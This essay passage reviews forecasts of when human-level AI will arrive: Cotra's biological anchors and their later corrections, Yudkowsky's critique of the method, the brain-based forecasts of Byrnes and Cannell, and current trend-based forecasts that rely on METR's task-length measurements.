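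Cotra didn't expect growth to stay constant. She assumed that spending on the largest training runs would leap ahead until 2025, then double every two years until one run cost 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and they too would run into a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, growth after 2025 comes to

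2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.6 times a year

before any of the limits apply. This slowdown is why Cotra's median was about 2052 or 2053, and not the early 2040s as in the table's slower column. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report, gives the probabilities as roughly 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the work, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

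### The error in algorithmic progress

By 2026 the forecast looked about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander reexamined it that February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten and found that the anchors were not the main problem.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, had already revised the model in 2023 by letting AI speed up its own development. In his version, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, impressive demonstrations attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI then begins to do some of the research itself. The size of the effect depends on how much more effective computation is needed for an AI that can do all human jobs than for one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson thought it was between 10 and a billion times as much, most likely about 10,000 times. These changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

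In 2025 John Crox compared the model's growth rates with figures that Epoch AI had since collected. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold by Epoch AI's figures, because each year companies used 3.6 times as much computation and better methods made each FLOP 3.0 times as effective. (The old total and the new hardware figure are both 3.6 by coincidence.) With the new growth rates, Davidson's model gave 2030.

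Alexander notes that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but left out the lengthening of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year when the real figure was 200 percent. Dividing the forecast growth of 3.6 times a year by 1.3 for algorithmic progress leaves 2.8 for hardware and spending. Correcting only algorithmic progress gives 2.8 × 3.0 ≈ 8.3 times a year, which cuts the wait for twelve orders of magnitude from 22 years to 13. Correcting only the hardware gives 3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 4.7 times a year and a wait of 18 years.

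Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a leading network from 2012, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something that nobody has built, and she said she had studied this part of the model least. Later research found that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer saves far more computation in large networks than in small ones.

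So Cotra could have been exactly right about the brain and still have got the date wrong by decades. It is too early to say that the corrected model works. Crox's date of 2030 agrees with what many other forecasters now think, but that is a much weaker test than agreement with events.

We can begin to test the anchors that require the least computation. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective computation passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ in 2025 and will reach the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ in 2028. The world economy isn't growing at anything close to 30 percent, which is some evidence against the lifetime anchor for networks trained with today's methods. It is too early to test the other anchors.

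### Twenty watts and a hundred steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written largely as an imaginary dialogue with Hans Moravec and others. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010. In the essay, his character expects human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached this speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Some readers thought the portrayal unfair, since the real Moravec had written in 1988 that a $1,000 computer would have the necessary power only by 2030.

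Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at a given level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but he wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the third. Nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers run on about 20 watts, as the brain does. In his view, matching the brain's operations per second is no better a guide, because brains and computers use their operations so differently.

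A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything people do in half a second must take no more than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once. A chip can do billions of sequential steps a second, so it can imitate many slow processors by taking turns, but many slow processors can't always imitate a fast one. A spreadsheet program might need a billion processors if each ran at 100 steps a second, but that wouldn't show that spreadsheets inherently need a lot of computation. Synapses are also noisy, so a brain would need more synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly than a chip needs transistors.

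Yudkowsky concluded that a builder who understood intelligence could make a human-level mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. That is probably true, but today's AI makes only limited use of a chip's speed. GPT-3 produces each piece of text by running through 96 layers, which is close to the brain's hundred steps. Models that reason at length before answering use many more steps.

Yudkowsky argues that there may be no conversion rate between brain operations and computer operations. With the wrong methods, no affordable amount of computation might be enough, and with much better ones a modest amount might do. This is a more serious problem for the forecast than an unknown rate, which it could handle fairly well, just as it handles uncertainty about how much computation a neuron performs. Cotra assigned a 10 percent probability to the possibility that no affordable amount would be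 enough. She thought that someone could defend 25 percent but didn't see how anyone could defend 50.

Holden Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. Her report estimated when people could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods, not whether they would build it that way. Epoch AI's summary accordingly describes the result as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. This is a fair defence of the model, but it makes 2050 a strange choice for the middle of a forecast. If somebody is likely to find a cheaper route first, the best guess should be earlier. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, and he now looks right about that.

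Yudkowsky was less successful at suggesting an anchor of his own. According to Alexander's earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky placed the right anchor somewhere between evolution, which finds things by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from experience. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. The range between the two is 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is much too wide to give a date.

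### The argument over who was right

Alexander's retrospective gave both sides some credit. Cotra bet that progress would be smooth and could be measured by effective computation, and Alexander thought this had held up. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to upset any such calculation, and Alexander saw none large enough to do so. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would probably come before 2050, because either current methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones. Alexander judged that conclusion basically right.

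Critics replied that a new paradigm had arrived in 2024, with models that reason at length. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much as GPT-4, but progress had sped up. Others answered that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so developers can't keep increasing its length as they increased training computation.

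The critics have a good factual case, since Epoch AI also attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models. Whether this counts against Cotra depends partly on how reasoning is classified. Her framework can count it as one more improvement in methods. But if every new method counts as another multiplier, no discovery could contradict the model, so the absence of a contradiction is poor evidence for it.

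Alexander also left open whether the anchors succeeded through good judgement or good luck. The lowest and highest estimates of the computation required roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who kept only the medium-horizon anchor would get almost the same date. Critics found this defence unconvincing. If counting the operations of worms is a bad way to estimate how much computation AI needs, an equally bad estimate on the other side doesn't make it a good one. Including worms also raises doubts about the reasoning behind the middle estimate.

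Alexander's test of the horizons has a further problem. He ruled out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people hours, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model in training must wait for useful feedback. A model that learns mostly by predicting the next word gets feedback almost immediately. If it can then complete a task that takes people hours, that is evidence for short horizons.

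The best argument that Cotra was lucky came from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's estimate was supposed to apply to the algorithms of 2020, and it included a factor for how much less efficient AI is than the brain. To choose this factor, she compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Almost none of these comparisons concerned the AI algorithms of 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same answer.

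That is a serious flaw. If methods improve threefold every year, then over twenty years they improve by

3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

so the computation needed should differ enormously between 2000 and 2020. A method that gives both years the same answer can be right for at most one of them. Cotra did use networks of the time to estimate how much data a model of a given size needs, so the objection doesn't apply to the whole calculation. But it does apply to the step from the brain to the machine, which is the step that made the anchors biological.

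Another reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's date, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable. Alexander doubted this, because she had used almost the only study of algorithmic progress that then existed. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so there were many other parts of the model she could have adjusted.

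Daniel Kokotajlo's experience supports the reader on that point. He remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to a value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. The critics think a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 only reflects its user's intuitions, but Kokotajlo says working with the model changed his. Even if the critics are right, writing the inputs down was useful because it let Crox find out which one was wrong.

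### Two forecasts that assume a simple brain

Steven Byrnes thinks the lifetime anchor is the right one for AI that learns as the brain does. In a 2021 essay, he compared a child's learning to the training of a network, and evolution to the researchers who write the learning algorithm, which they can do without 10⁴¹ FLOP. His argument depends on his claim that most of the brain learns from scratch. If the cortex started with a lot of inborn knowledge, the estimate would have to include some of evolution's computation.

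On Byrnes's view, the formula for the wait gives a negative number. GPT-4's training used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴. Byrnes more recently guessed that a brain-like system would need a thousandth of GPT-4's total, which is one-fiftieth of the anchor. Even if researchers needed a thousand complete attempts to get the design right, the compute required would rise only from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which large companies can afford.

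Cotra's objection that a company would already have done this is weak here, because nobody knows the algorithm. But for the same reason, the anchor no longer provides a date. It shows that hardware won't delay brain-like AI, so the date depends entirely on when someone finds the design.

Jacob Cannell gets a date from the brain more directly. He argued in *Brain Efficiency* that brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency, so AI will use computation and data "in predictable brain like ways". In a later essay, from 2022, he proposed that an animal's or a network's ability depends mainly on its "cumulative optimization power", which he estimated from the computation used in its training. He found that these estimates put various animals and artificial networks in roughly the order one would rank them by ability. By extending the trend in AI training, he estimated a 75 percent chance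 of AGI by 2032.

Cannell's forecast is about the purest one based on the simple-network view, since it needs almost no facts about the brain's parts. It is also easy to fit to past results, because no common test covers ravens and language models, so their ranking depends on the forecaster's judgement. GPT-4 is a problem for the forecast, because its training took more computation than Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, yet it couldn't do many things people can. Cannell could answer that GPT-4 had far fewer weights than a brain has synapses.

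Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree completely about how efficient the brain is, yet both expect human-level AI early. If the brain is near the limit of efficiency, AI should reach human level once it has had as much training as a brain, which will be soon. If the brain is very wasteful, AI could reach it with less training.

### What forecasters rely on now

In February 2026, Alexander reported that most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who thought that the current methods would fail. In 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than events. Alexander guessed that she had since moved it earlier.

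The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo sees his work as building on Cotra's, but he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. The group relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months.

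Early in 2026 the best models could do about half of the software tasks that take a person six hours, and the length of task they could do half the time was doubling roughly every five months. A working month is about 170 hours, nearly five doublings from six hours, so on that trend AI would do half of month-long software tasks by early 2028. Trends like this can change, and software tasks are easier to check than most work. In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous one. The group changed its estimate for a reason unrelated to neurons or genomes: it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

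Most prominent sceptics have also stopped arguing from the brain's complexity. Dettmers, who once did, now argues from the limits of hardware. Marcus bets that AI will fail at particular tasks. Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, mainly because models can't yet learn on the job or use computers reliably. He loosely compared the missing abilities to parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, but didn't use the comparison to calculate a date.

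A few people, including Byrnes and Marblestone, still base their case mainly on claims about the brain, but neither of these two concludes that human-level AI must be far away. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (2025), a neuroscience paper from the University of Illinois, is more pessimistic, and its subtitle states that "new computing paradigms would be needed for devices to replicate us". But replicating people is a much stricter test than doing their intellectual work, and a machine could do that work without replicating them.
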